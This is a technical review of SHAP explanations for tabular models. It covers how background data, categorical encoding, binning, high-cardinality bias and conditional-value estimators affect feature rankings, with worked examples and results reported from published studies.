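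Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, measured how far path-dependent values are from the conditional ones. They trained a random forest on 10,000 simulated rows with five normally distributed inputs, every pair correlated at 0.7, so they could closely approximate the correct conditional values. They added up the relative errors of the five SHAP values for each of 1,000 new cases. This sum averaged 3.31 for path-dependent TreeSHAP, or about 66% per input, and 0.90 for their own estimator.

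The effect on the ranking was smaller. Path-dependent TreeSHAP identified 86% of the inputs with the three highest or lowest values, compared with 94% for the new estimator, but picking three of the five inputs at random would get 60% right. When the researchers varied the correlation from 0 to 0.99, path-dependent TreeSHAP did well with independent inputs and fell behind the new estimator as the correlation rose. The main advantage of path-dependent TreeSHAP is speed. For 1,000 cases from a census dataset with 12 inputs, it took about 3 seconds, while the new estimator took about a minute.

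These errors are measured against the conditional values. Someone who wants marginal values can avoid the problem by supplying background rows. With those rows, two trees that compute the same function get the same SHAP values, whatever the order of their splits.

### Current software defaults

Since version 0.47, the default setting of SHAP's tree explainer has been "auto", which calculates marginal values if the user supplies background data and path-dependent values if not. Omitting the background data therefore changes the type of SHAP value, and a slightly different ranking may be the only sign. For a classifier, only the marginal option can divide up the predicted probability, and many boosted-tree models are explained on the log-odds scale instead.

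For other kinds of model, users often supply a large background without realising that the software uses only part of it. SHAP's Independent masker, which fills in absent inputs in tables, keeps at most 100 background rows by default, sampling at random if there are more. The Partition masker, which accounts for clusters of correlated inputs, has the same limit. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, 100 rows gave the least stable rankings of all the sizes tested.

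Speed warnings also push users toward small backgrounds. In an example on the *Shapley Additive Explanations* documentation page for InterpretML, another explanation package, the software warns that using 455 background rows could be slow and suggests a random sample or a k-means summary instead.

If the user supplies no background, the R package kernelshap instead draws one from the rows being explained, provided there are enough of them, according to RDocumentation. The default sample size is 200, as ModelOriented's *Kernel SHAP* shows. Drawing the background this way is reasonable if those rows represent the whole population. But if a lender explains only its rejected applicants, the package compares them with one another, and the reasons they share largely disappear from the results.

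### Choosing a background and reporting it

The question should determine the background:

| Question | Suitable background |
|---|---|
| Why is this applicant's score unusual? | A random sample of all applicants |
| Why did the model reject this applicant but accept similar ones? | The nearest accepted applicants |
| Why do this year's predictions differ from last year's? | Last year's rows |
| How does this patient differ from a healthy one? | Healthy patients of a similar age, or one carefully chosen row |
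| Which inputs account for differences within a group? | A random sample of that group |

A narrow background can hide the effect an analyst is looking for. If every background row describes a woman, the marginal SHAP value of sex is zero for any woman, even if the model gives women much lower scores than men. The matched baseline that Sundararajan and Najmi suggest for advising applicants is therefore unsuitable for checking whether the model discriminates.

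For readers to interpret or reproduce a ranking, a study should report:

- which population the background rows came from, and how many the software actually used after any sampling
- whether they were real rows, averages or cluster centres, and how any summary treated categorical columns
- the reference prediction and the background means of the leading inputs
- the software version, the type of SHAP value and the scale of the output.

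Repeating the calculation with several random backgrounds of the same size shows how much the ranking depends on which rows were sampled, though not how much it would change if the model were retrained. If inputs swap places between repeats, the study needs more background rows or should report those inputs as tied. If two populations are both reasonable choices but give different rankings, adding rows won't resolve the difference, and the study should show both rankings.

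## What happens when inputs are categorical, binned or differ in number of values?

SHAP divides a prediction among the columns it is given, so the feature ranking can change depending on how categories are turned into columns or whether age is entered in years or in bands. This can happen even if the inputs are independent and the background data are well chosen.

### One categorical input, several players

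Suppose a fraud model flags a payment if it is large and comes from country a. Let x be 1 for a large payment and 0 otherwise, and let z be the country. The model is f = x·[z = a], where the bracket is 1 when z = a and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that 5% of payments are large, that payments come equally often from ten countries, and that size and country are independent. The case to explain is a large payment from country a.

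| Inputs known | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.005 |
| size | 0.1 |
| country | 0.05 |
| both | 1 |

Size adds 0.095 if it comes before country and 0.95 if it comes after, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.5225. Country adds 0.045 if it comes first and 0.9 if it comes second, which averages to 0.4725. Size ranks first because a large payment is rarer than a payment from country a.

Now suppose the analyst dummy-encodes country and leaves out the column for country a. The model receives nine 0/1 columns for the other countries, and nine zeros mean country a. Its predictions are the same as before, but SHAP now has ten players instead of two.

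With conditional values, each known zero rules out one country. After one zero, the probability of country a rises from 1/10 to 1/9, and after m zeros it is 1/(10 − m). If size comes after m of the nine columns, it therefore adds 0.95/(10 − m). All ten positions are equally likely, so

$$\phi_{\text{size}}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=0}^{9}\frac{0.95}{10-m}\approx 0.278$$

The nine country columns share the other 0.717, and country now ranks first by a wide margin. As a single input, country came before size in half of the orders, but all nine columns come before size in only a tenth of them. Until the last column is known, the payment could still be from another country.

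The result also depends on which country the analyst leaves out:

| How country enters the calculation | Size | Country (sum of its columns) |
|---|---|---|
| One categorical input | 0.523 | 0.473 |
| Ten one-hot columns | 0.561 | 0.434 |
| Nine dummy columns, another country left out | 0.550 | 0.445 |
| Nine dummy columns, country a left out | 0.278 | 0.717 |

If country a has its own column, that column alone can show where the payment came from, so the sums stay close to the values for a single input. Software often leaves out the category that comes first alphabetically, regardless of the question being asked.

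### When can the columns be added up?

With marginal values, the sums in this example are correct even if the column for country a is left out. When m columns are known to be zero, a background row supplies the other 9 − m, and they are all zero with probability (m + 1)/10. The amount that size adds therefore rises in equal steps from 0.095 to 0.95, so its average is the midpoint, and size again gets 0.5225.

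That is a coincidence of this example. Filom and colleagues describe the idea that the columns' marginal values add up to the value of the original variable as a "common misconception". The marginal version can combine a 1 for the explained case's country with a 1 for a background row's country, which produces a payment from two countries at once. The sums then depend on the model's output for such rows.

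Suppose country a keeps its column and the analyst leaves out another country. If the model uses only the column for country a, the sums are still correct. A second model, which returns 0 whenever two country columns are 1, gives the same output as the first on every real payment, but size now gets 0.396 and country gets 0.599, so country ranks first. Filom and colleagues prove that the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley formula that keeps each variable's columns together in the order, always gives the right total.

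Adding up marginal values is also safe if the model is additive, meaning that each category adds a fixed amount to the output. The values of the individual columns can still mislead. Suppose three equally common job types, A, B and C, add 0, 3 and 6 points. Job B adds the average amount, so the SHAP value of job type for someone with job B is 0. If the analyst leaves out the column for A, the column for B gets +2 and the column for C gets −2. If the analyst leaves out the column for C instead, the column for A gets +2 and the column for B gets −2, so the value for job B changes sign even though the model's predictions are the same.

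A one-hot encoded variable's place in a global ranking also depends on when its columns' SHAP values are added up. Suppose a variable has ten equally common categories, half of which add 1 point to the prediction while the other half subtract 1. As a single input, its SHAP value is always +1 or −1, so its global importance is 1. With one-hot encoding, each column has a global importance of only 0.18, so a chart of single columns would place all ten below an input with a global importance of 0.3. Adding up the ten bars would give 1.8, which is too high. To get the correct value of 1, the analyst has to add up the columns' SHAP values for each case before taking absolute values and averaging.

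### Which changes of coding are harmless?

Amoukou and colleagues prove that conditional SHAP values don't change when someone re-expresses a continuous input by a smooth, reversible formula, such as replacing income by its logarithm, and adjusts the model to give the same predictions. (The temperature example with a row of zeros doesn't contradict this, because 0°C and 0°F are different backgrounds.) They also prove that encoding a categorical input leaves these values unchanged if all its columns count as one player, which gives the variable a single group value.

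Both results apply to a single model written in two ways. A model trained on log income may still not match one trained on income, because training may find a different function.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the effect of summing SHAP values across a category's encoded columns. They simulated a model with three continuous inputs and a three-level category that changed the continuous inputs' coefficients. In one case they show, the category's sum had a different sign under dummy encoding than under one-hot encoding. Over 1,000 new cases, the sums were often far from the correct values, and dummy encoding did much worse than one-hot. The continuous inputs' values were also wrong, since all the values have to add up to the same total.

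The effect was milder on real data. In *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, an earlier version of the work, Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) trained a random forest to predict income from marital status, type of employer, race and education. Ranking the four inputs by sums gave a different order than ranking them by group values for 10% of 5,000 people. For one person, education was important according to the sum but not the group value. They calculated both with path-dependent TreeSHAP, so the 10% measures the effect of summing under that algorithm rather than under exact conditional values.

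Making the encoding part of the model is a simple way to avoid the problem. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes this as f(x) = g(T(x)), where T encodes the original row and g is the trained model. SHAP then replaces a person's whole occupation with another person's, so no row can have two occupations or none. Each original variable gets one SHAP value, so there is no need to add up values across encoded columns.

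This approach is slower because the usual tree algorithms work on the columns that the trees split, so the analyst has to use a method that works for any model, such as Kernel SHAP. In an experiment in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026), Kernel SHAP took about 2.5 seconds per explanation for a forest of 200 trees. The forest received 106 columns, but Kernel SHAP handled only 12 inputs.

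### Grouping ages into bands

Binning replaces a continuous input with a few ranges. The earlier blood-pressure model added half a point per year of age, and the background had equal numbers of people aged 30, 50 and 70. A 50-year-old's SHAP value for age was 0. If we put a boundary at 60 and replace each age with the average of its band, the 50-year-old counts as 40 and gets −5. With the boundary at 40, they count as 60 and get +5. The global importance of age is 6.7 in all three versions, so binning can change individual explanations a lot while the global ranking stays the same.

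Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, used US census data to measure the effect of binning on SHAP explanations. The data covered 46,144 people from Virginia, and the models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 from eight inputs, five of them categorical. The researchers divided age into different numbers of bands, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people, and trained a new boosted-tree model each time.

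Age became less important as the bands became wider. With five or ten bands, its rank changed by as much as 20 places for some people. Among people for whom age had ranked first, it often fell three to five places. The effect also varied between age groups, so binning can change the explanations for some people much more than for others.

A small change in the SHAP value of age could shift it 20 places in the ranking. The dataset has only eight inputs, so the ranking must count one-hot columns separately, and many of these columns probably have SHAP values close to zero.

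Training a new model also makes the result harder to interpret. A model given only whether someone is over 50 has less information about age and may rely on it less, so a lower SHAP value for age can be correct for that model.

Hwang and colleagues also give an example in which the model stays the same. They divided age into 12 equal bands and replaced one person's age with the median age of its band. The size of the SHAP value for age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first place to fifth.

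Patel studied this situation more systematically, with a random forest trained on an older census dataset. Patel kept the forest fixed but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its band, using three, five or ten bands. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 was treated as 29. Patel explained the predictions for 120 people with Kernel SHAP. Because its results vary slightly from run to run, Patel also repeated the calculation without binning to see how much the values changed by chance.

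| Bands | Typical change in the SHAP value of age | Compared with repeating the calculation | Rank correlation with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 times | 0.979 |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9 times | 0.993 |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3 times | 1.000 |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17 times | 0.993 |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 10 times | 0.993 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2 times | 1.000 |

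The SHAP values are in units of predicted probability, so the largest typical change was about 2 percentage points. The rankings hardly changed, and the top three inputs were usually the same. But with the coarsest bands, age moved at least one place in the ranking for 80% of people.

Comparing predictions would reveal few of these changes. Binning changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. In every version, at least 45% of people kept the same class, but their SHAP value for age shifted by more than almost any shift seen in the repeat runs.

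Patel proves that, for Kernel SHAP, binning ages before they enter a fixed model is equivalent to rounding the ages of both the explained case and the background rows without changing the model. The explanation therefore changes because it compares a person of a slightly different age with people of slightly different ages.

The two studies differ in their models, their data and the columns they ranked, which may explain why they seem to disagree about rankings. Patel ranked 12 original variables, which removes the many near-zero columns. Together, the results suggest that fine bands are fairly harmless when ranking whole variables, while a few wide bands can matter for individual people.

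### Merging categories

Merging categories is the equivalent of binning for inputs without an order, and it can remove an effect entirely. Suppose three equally common regions add 3, −3 and 0 points to the output, so the global importance of region is 2. If the analyst merges the first two regions and retrains the model, the merged region and the remaining one both have an average effect of 0. The importance of region then falls to 0, even though the original three regions differ as much as before.

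Hwang and colleagues tried this with race by keeping one category separate, merging all the others and retraining the income model. Whichever category they kept, the average SHAP value of race fell and race ranked first for fewer people. When they kept Asian people separate, race ranked first for very few people, but its average SHAP value for them was higher than before the merge.

Hwang and colleagues also merged categories in other combinations. On a second dataset, about public health insurance, putting White and Black people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero. They suspect that being White is a strong signal on its own and that merging dilutes it.

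They added up the SHAP values of the one-hot columns for race to get a single value. Merging categories changes the number of columns, and this alone can change the sum, as the fraud example shows. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the summing rather than from the lost information.

### Why trees favour inputs with many values

Some tree packages, such as LightGBM and CatBoost, accept categorical inputs directly. This avoids extra players, but not a different problem with high-cardinality inputs.

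A decision tree algorithm repeatedly splits the training rows in two, each time trying the available inputs and keeping the split that most reduces the error on the training data. An input with two values has only one possible split, while a continuous input can have nearly as many as there are rows. For a categorical input with K levels, Adler and Painsky (2021) explain in *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection* that the standard algorithm sorts the levels by their average outcome and then tries the K − 1 places to divide them. An input with more possible splits has more chances to offer one that reduces the training error by chance.

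If 6,000 coin tosses are recorded with two useless inputs, one with two equally common categories and one with a hundred, the share of heads in the two large categories will differ by about 1 percentage point on average. Each of the hundred small categories has only 60 tosses, so their shares vary much more. If the algorithm sorts these small categories by share of heads and splits them in half, the upper half will have about 55% heads and the lower half about 45%. The hundred-category input therefore looks far more useful, although neither input can predict a new toss.

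SHAP inherits this bias from the model. If a tree splits on a useless input, its output can change with that input, so the input gets nonzero SHAP values. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, shows this with a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The inputs were age, sex, ticket class and the passenger's number in the dataset. The number has nothing to do with survival, but it received noticeable global importance.

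Loecher describes such results as a violation of the property that a missing input should get zero. That seems too strong, because the forest uses the passenger number and the dummy axiom applies only to inputs that never change v. The SHAP values describe the forest correctly, but it is a mistake to conclude from them that the passenger number carries information about survival.

Small samples and deep trees make the problem worse. Loecher simulated 120 cases with one continuous input and four categorical ones, with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Only the two-category input affected the outcome, raising its probability from 35% to 65%. SHAP still strongly favoured the continuous input and those with many categories. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) found in simulations that SHAP's bias grows with tree depth. It also proved an upper limit on the bias of an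 older importance measure, which is based on how much each split reduces the training error. This limit shrinks as the minimum leaf size increases.

More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Adler and Painsky simulated 6,000 cases with one continuous input and four categorical inputs, which had 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories. Only the ten-category input affected the outcome, which had a probability of 70% for half of that input's categories and 30% for the other half. In LightGBM, this input received 55% of the total SHAP importance, and the four useless inputs shared the other 45%. In CatBoost, it received 90%. CatBoost replaces each category with a statistic of past outcomes, calculated to limit the influence of a row's own outcome.

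### Corrections for the bias

Each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample of the rows, and the rows it didn't use are called out-of-bag. Loecher found that calculating SHAP values only on out-of-bag rows did not remove the importance of the passenger number. Trees that split on the number during training also use it to make predictions for new passengers.

Multiplying each SHAP value by the actual outcome (1 for survivors, 0 for the others) before averaging did work. Suppose the passenger number raises the output by 0.1 for half of the new passengers and lowers it by 0.1 for the rest. Its average absolute SHAP value is 0.1. But if the number is useless, the survivors will include about as many people with +0.1 as with −0.1, so their average will be close to zero. The weighted score therefore measures whether an input's contributions agree with real outcomes. It no longer measures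 how much the model relies on the input, which someone debugging the model would want to know.

Loecher also tested how well different importance scores separate useful inputs from useless ones. The simulation had 1,000 cases and 50 inputs with between 2 and 51 distinct values. Five of the inputs affected the outcome. Loecher judged each score by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen useful input above a randomly chosen useless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This probability was 0.66 for ordinary SHAP importance. Using only out-of-bag rows raised it to 0.73, and using only the rows each tree trained on lowered it to 0.56. The older measure based on training error reached only 0.10 because it nearly always ranked the useless inputs higher. A corrected version of that measure, which combines training and out-of-bag rows, did best at 0.92.

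All five useful inputs in this test came from the ten with the fewest values, which puts any score that favours inputs with many values at a disadvantage. A score that simply ranked inputs with few values higher would do very well. The test therefore can't show whether a correction would unfairly penalise a useful input with many values, such as a postcode.

Adler and Painsky change how the trees are built instead of correcting the importance scores. At each split, their algorithm divides the rows into five parts, finds each input's best split on four and checks it on the fifth. It then chooses the input that does best on the held-out rows, and stops splitting if no input helps. In their simulation, the useful input received 99.5% of the importance, compared with 42% in LightGBM. These figures measure importance by the reduction in training error, not by SHAP.

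They also tried the method on 32,769 requests by Amazon employees for access to company resources. One input, the identity of the resource, had 7,518 categories. The standard packages gave it high importance, but LightGBM predicted better without it. The new method gave it little importance and predicted about as well as LightGBM, but less well than CatBoost, the most accurate model on this dataset.

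Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, take a different approach and ask how easily each SHAP value could have been different. They keep the splits of the tree but imagine that a few extra cases with unknown outcomes had fallen into its leaves. If a leaf contains N cases, n of them positive, and m extra cases arrive, its predicted probability could lie anywhere in the range

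$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\ \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right]$$

With two extra cases, the share of positives can range from 0.25 to 0.75 in a leaf with one positive out of two, but only from 0.49 to 0.51 in a leaf with 50 out of 100. SHAP values are weighted sums of the leaf outputs, so each SHAP value also has a range. Useless inputs with many values tend to create small leaves, so their SHAP values have wide ranges. To rank inputs cautiously, Zhu and colleagues take the smallest absolute value in each range and average it over many cases.

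They repeated Loecher's test with 2,000 cases and compared five scores:

| Score | Probability of ranking a useful input above a useless one |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 0.82 |
| Smallest absolute value in the range | 0.83 |
| Largest absolute value in the range | 0.81 |
| SHAP reduced where training and new data disagree | 0.79 |
| Smoothed out-of-bag SHAP | 0.85 |

The differences are small and each figure averages only five repetitions, so the test doesn't show a clear winner. The cautious score is only slightly better than ordinary SHAP, although in a separate simulation it reduced the importance of useless inputs with many values.

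Ordinary SHAP improved from 0.66 to 0.82 between the two studies, which is more than any correction to the SHAP scores gained within either test. Zhu and colleagues had twice as many cases and required at least five in each leaf, whereas Loecher allowed leaves with a single case. Other differences may have contributed, but requiring larger leaves is an easy precaution before using a more complicated score. Another is to add a column of random numbers with as many distinct values as the suspicious input, then retrain the model. If the random column gets similar importance, the ranking is no evidence that the suspicious input is useful.

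### Rare conditions and continuous measurements

Even with a perfect model and independent inputs, a rare condition with a large effect can rank below an input with a small effect on everyone, as an earlier example showed. To see how much this depends on how common the condition is, suppose an additive model uses a medical condition that affects 2% of people and adds 5 points to the output, and a measurement with a standard normal distribution that adds 0.5 points per unit.

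The SHAP value of the condition is 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 for people who have it and −0.1 for everyone else. Its global importance is

$$0.02\times 4.9+0.98\times 0.1=0.196$$

The average distance of a standard normal variable from zero is about 0.798, so the measurement's global importance is 0.5 × 0.798 = 0.399. This is twice the importance of the condition, so the measurement ranks first, although a person's measurement would have to be 9.8 standard deviations from the mean to matter as much as having the condition.

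For a 0/1 input with effect β and prevalence p in an additive model, the general formula is

$$I=2\,|\beta|\,p\,(1-p)$$

The condition's importance is largest when half of the population has it, and is roughly proportional to prevalence when the condition is rare. If the condition affected 5% of people instead of 2%, its importance would be 0.475 and it would rank first. The same model can therefore produce different rankings in a general practice and a specialist clinic, even if the condition has the same effect on every patient's prediction.

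The ranking also depends on how we average the SHAP values. If we square them, average them and take the square root, rare large values count for more. The condition then scores 0.70 and the measurement 0.50, which reverses the ranking. Both averages are reasonable summaries.

Rescaling the inputs before training doesn't change the SHAP values if the model's predictions stay the same. Dividing the 0/1 column by its standard deviation, for example, would then change its coefficient but not its SHAP values.

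Global importance alone is not enough to compare different kinds of inputs in a table. For a rare category, a study can also report its prevalence and the average SHAP value among the people who have it (2% and 4.9 in this example). For a continuous input, it can report the SHAP values at a low and a high percentile.

Analysts also merge rare categories into "other" more often than common ones. Suppose an analyst groups the 2% with the serious condition with another 18% whose conditions have no effect, then retrains the model. The merged category has an average effect of 0.5 points. The variable's global importance falls only from 0.196 to 0.16, but its SHAP value for a person with the serious condition falls from 4.9 to 0.4.

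## How well can conditional SHAP values be estimated for mixed data?

Conditional SHAP values are hard to estimate because almost every coalition needs its own conditional expectation. The only easy coalitions are the one with no inputs known and the one with all inputs known. With 14 inputs, that leaves 16,382 expectations to estimate.

Categorical features make conditional SHAP values harder to estimate because few rows match once several features are fixed. The Adult dataset, taken from the 1994 US census, has eight categorical inputs, including 16 levels of education, 14 occupations and 7 kinds of marital status. These three allow 1,568 combinations, so with 30,000 training rows there are about 19 people per combination on average. All eight allow 27 million combinations, so most have no matching row.

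An estimator therefore has to use rows that don't match exactly. Suppose a model scores credit risk as 100 minus income in thousands, and we know only that the applicant is a dentist. If the average income is 40, the marginal version gives 60. If dentists earn 75 on average, the correct conditional value is 25. With only four dentists in the data and a standard deviation of 30 in their incomes, an average over those four typically misses by about 15. Grouping them with doctors and lawyers might give 120 rows with an average income of 65. The estimate would then be 35, which is more stable but 10 points too high.

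### Sampling and regression

There are two main ways to estimate a conditional expectation. The first works like the marginal version, except that it draws the absent values from an estimate of their distribution given the known ones, so how realistic the combined inputs are depends on how accurate that estimate is.

The second way is to train a regression that predicts the model's output f(x) from the known inputs alone. This works because the conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error. This method runs the model only on real rows, so it avoids off-support inputs.

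Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compared many versions of both:

| Method | How it estimates v(S) | Categorical inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical weighting | Averages over training rows, with more weight on those that resemble the explained case on the known inputs | Need numeric columns, such as one-hot |
| Gaussian | Draws from a fitted multivariate normal distribution | Need numeric columns |
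| Gaussian copula | Keeps each input's own distribution but models the dependence as normal | Need numeric columns |
| Conditional inference trees | Draws from training rows in the same leaf of a tree | Accepted directly |
| Variational autoencoder | Draws from a neural network that has learned to fill in hidden inputs | Accepted directly |
| Separate regressions | Trains one regression per coalition | Accepted directly by many regressions |
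| Surrogate regression | Trains one regression for all coalitions, with extra 0/1 columns that mark the absent inputs | Accepted directly by many regressions |

One-hot encoding greatly increases the computation needed for conditional SHAP values because each column becomes a player. Ten inputs with four categories each have 1,024 coalitions. After encoding, with one category left out per input, they become 30 columns with over a billion coalitions.

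A variational autoencoder needs only one network for all coalitions. In *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2022) hide random subsets of inputs during training and teach the network to predict them from the rest. One part of the network maps the known inputs to a distribution over a few latent variables. Another part takes a draw from that distribution and produces a normal distribution for each unknown continuous input and a set of probabilities for each unknown categorical one. The network uses one-hot columns internally but returns whole categories, so SHAP still counts each categorical input as one player. The network can also learn from rows with missing values.

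Surrogate regression also needs just one model, but its training table repeats every row once for each coalition. For 1,000 rows and 8 inputs, the table has 254,000 rows. For the Adult dataset, it would have 491 million rows, and the methods that needed the full table ran out of memory.

### Conditional inference trees

Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas (2020), in *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values*, designed the tree method for mixed inputs. For each coalition, it works as follows:

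1. Take the known inputs as predictors and all the absent inputs together as the outcome.
2. Test whether each known input is independent of the absent ones, and combine the results into one overall test. If the overall test finds no dependence, stop.
3. Otherwise, choose the known input with the strongest evidence of dependence, and only then look for the best place to split it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in each branch until no branch splits.
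5. Find the leaf that the explained case falls into. Draw the absent inputs from the training rows in that leaf, splice them with the known values and average the model's outputs.

Choosing the input before the split point avoids trees' usual bias towards inputs with many distinct values. The method also adapts to the strength of the dependence. If the tests detect no dependence, the tree is a single leaf containing all the training rows, and the result is the marginal value.

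Redelmeier and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known conditional SHAP values. They drew correlated normal variables, cut some of them into categories and fitted a linear model to 1,000 rows. With two continuous inputs and two four-level categorical ones, the average errors were:

| Correlation | Independence assumed | Trees | Gaussian, one-hot | Empirical, one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
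| 0 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.057 | 0.085 |
| 0.1 | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.059 | 0.085 |
| 0.3 | 0.218 | 0.107 | 0.066 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.352 | 0.106 | 0.066 | 0.091 |
| 0.8 | 0.552 | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.097 |
| 0.9 | 0.651 | 0.092 | 0.242 | 0.103 |

The Gaussian method did best at correlations of 0.1 to 0.5, but the test conditions favoured it. The data came from normal variables, and the model was linear, so the fractions that this method puts in one-hot columns had little effect. They would have a larger effect on a tree model that splits those columns at 0.5.

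The trees' clearest advantage was speed. They took 0.08 seconds per explained case, and the two one-hot methods in the table took 9 and 72 times as long. In simulations with only categorical inputs, Redelmeier and colleagues ran the one-hot methods on at most four inputs because using more took too long. Their results include several exceptions, at correlations of 0.1 and 0.3, to their claim that the trees always beat the one-hot methods in those simulations.

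They also explained a model of late repayment on home-equity loans, with 21 continuous and two categorical inputs. For six of these inputs, the marginal values were close to zero for most customers, but the tree-based values were not. Each of the six was strongly related to at least one other input, so the difference may arise because conditional values can give credit to inputs the model hardly uses.

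### Measuring error without the true values

In real data, nobody knows the true conditional SHAP values. Researchers therefore compare estimators with a score called MSE_v, which measures how far the estimated v(S) is from the full prediction, averaged over n test cases and all coalitions except the two easy ones:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_v=\frac{1}{2^M-2}\sum_{S}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x^{(k)})-\hat v(S,x^{(k)})\bigr)^2$$

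Even a perfect estimator scores above zero, because knowing some of the inputs doesn't determine the prediction. On average, the score splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl(f-\hat v\bigr)^2=\mathbb{E}\bigl(v_{\text{true}}-\hat v\bigr)^2+\mathbb{E}\bigl(f-v_{\text{true}}\bigr)^2$$

The first part is estimation error. The second is the spread of predictions among cases that share the same known inputs, and no estimator can reduce it.

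For the model f = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5, the correct conditional value given x₁ is 1.5x₁. Once x₁ is known, x₂ still has a variance of 0.75, so the best possible score is 0.75. The marginal version uses x₁ as the value and scores 1. An estimator that scores 0.80 has removed four fifths of the avoidable error, but an analyst who doesn't know the minimum sees only a drop from 1 to 0.80.

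In one of the 2022 simulations, with five continuous inputs and 1,000 training rows, the true value function scored 0.4285, the autoencoder 0.4402 and the independence method 0.5821. The autoencoder's score was about a quarter lower than the independence method's. But the avoidable error, meaning the excess over the true value function's score, was about 13 times as large for the independence method (0.1536) as for the autoencoder (0.0117).

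MSE_v also measures errors in v rather than in the SHAP values, and errors for different coalitions can cancel when the SHAP values are computed. With ten inputs and 1,000 rows, the Gaussian method had a slightly lower MSE_v than the autoencoder (0.373 against 0.380), but its SHAP values were a third less accurate. Still, in the 2023 simulations, methods with a low MSE_v usually had accurate SHAP values.

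Another weakness is that MSE_v weights all coalitions equally, while the Shapley formula gives equal total weight to each coalition size. With 14 inputs, 82% of the coalitions in the score contain between five and nine known inputs, and fewer than 0.2% contain one or 13. A method could therefore do badly on the smallest and largest coalitions with little effect on its score.

### Results in simulations

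The main simulations in the 2023 comparison had eight normally distributed inputs, 1,000 training rows and 250 cases to explain. The Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate because they assumed the right distribution. Trees and the autoencoder generally came next at low and moderate correlations, but separate regressions matched or beat them at high correlations. When Olsen and colleagues used skewed data instead, the Gaussian method did worse, and the autoencoder generally ranked second, behind a method that assumed the correct skewed distribution.

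Regressions worked best when they resembled the model being explained. Separate linear regressions were excellent for a linear model without interactions but poor once the model included interactions.

In February 2026, Olsen and Christensen tried a newer regression method in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*. The method, TabPFN, is a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes the training rows of a new table as input and predicts the outcome for other rows without retraining. This is useful because estimating conditional SHAP values can require thousands of separate regressions on the same table.

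TabPFN was tested on the hardest simulation from 2023, in which the model combined curved effects with interactions. It was the most accurate of the regression methods, but the Gaussian and copula methods were better. It beat the trees and the autoencoder at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 but not at 0 or 0.3. By default, TabPFN averages eight predictions from slightly altered inputs. Using one prediction instead cut the total time from 210 to 64 seconds with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

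### Results on real data

Both studies used the same models and data. The Abalone models predict the age of shellfish from seven closely correlated measurements, with or without sex as a three-level category. The other models predict diabetes progression, red wine quality, and whether a person in the Adult data earns over $50,000. The table gives MSE_v for some of the methods. The TabPFN results come from a version that was also trained on real tables and averages eight predictions.

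| Method | Abalone, continuous | Abalone, mixed | Diabetes | Wine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence assumed | 8.679 | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Conditional inference trees | 1.393 | 1.424 | 0.158 | 0.102 | too slow |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.182 | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate linear regressions | 1.684 | 1.581 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 1.259 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
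| Separate CatBoost models | 1.190 | 1.213 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Separate TabPFN regressions | 1.136 | 1.142 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

On the mixed Abalone data, every method that accounts for dependence did far better than the independence method. TabPFN reduced the autoencoder's score by about 3% and took 4 minutes instead of nearly 12 hours. (The times aren't directly comparable because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods on ordinary ones.)

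The wine and Adult models consist of decision trees, so their outputs change in steps, and tree-based regressions explained them best. On Adult, the CatBoost regressions took 35 days and TabPFN took three days. Using one TabPFN prediction instead of eight cut TabPFN's time to about 11 hours, with nearly the same score. The best methods scored close together and the test set had only 162 people, so their ranking is uncertain.

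On the wine data, the TabPFN versions did much worse than the random forests, scoring between 0.129 and 0.145 against the forests' 0.071. Olsen and Christensen are therefore too generous in describing TabPFN as only marginally worse than the best method where it doesn't win. The weakest TabPFN versions were no better than assuming independence. Even the best removed at most about a fifth of the avoidable error from assuming independence, because the unavoidable part can't be much above the forests' 0.071.

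A shortcut with TabPFN also failed. TabPFN accepts missing values, so one can give it the full training table once and, for each coalition, leave the absent inputs blank in the rows to be predicted. On the diabetes data, one version of this scored 0.404, twice as high as assuming independence. Olsen and Christensen suspect the reason is that the synthetic tables used to train TabPFN seldom had entire columns missing. It helped considerably to blank inputs in the training rows too, but TabPFN's limit of 50,000 rows left only about three rows per coalition for the Adult data.

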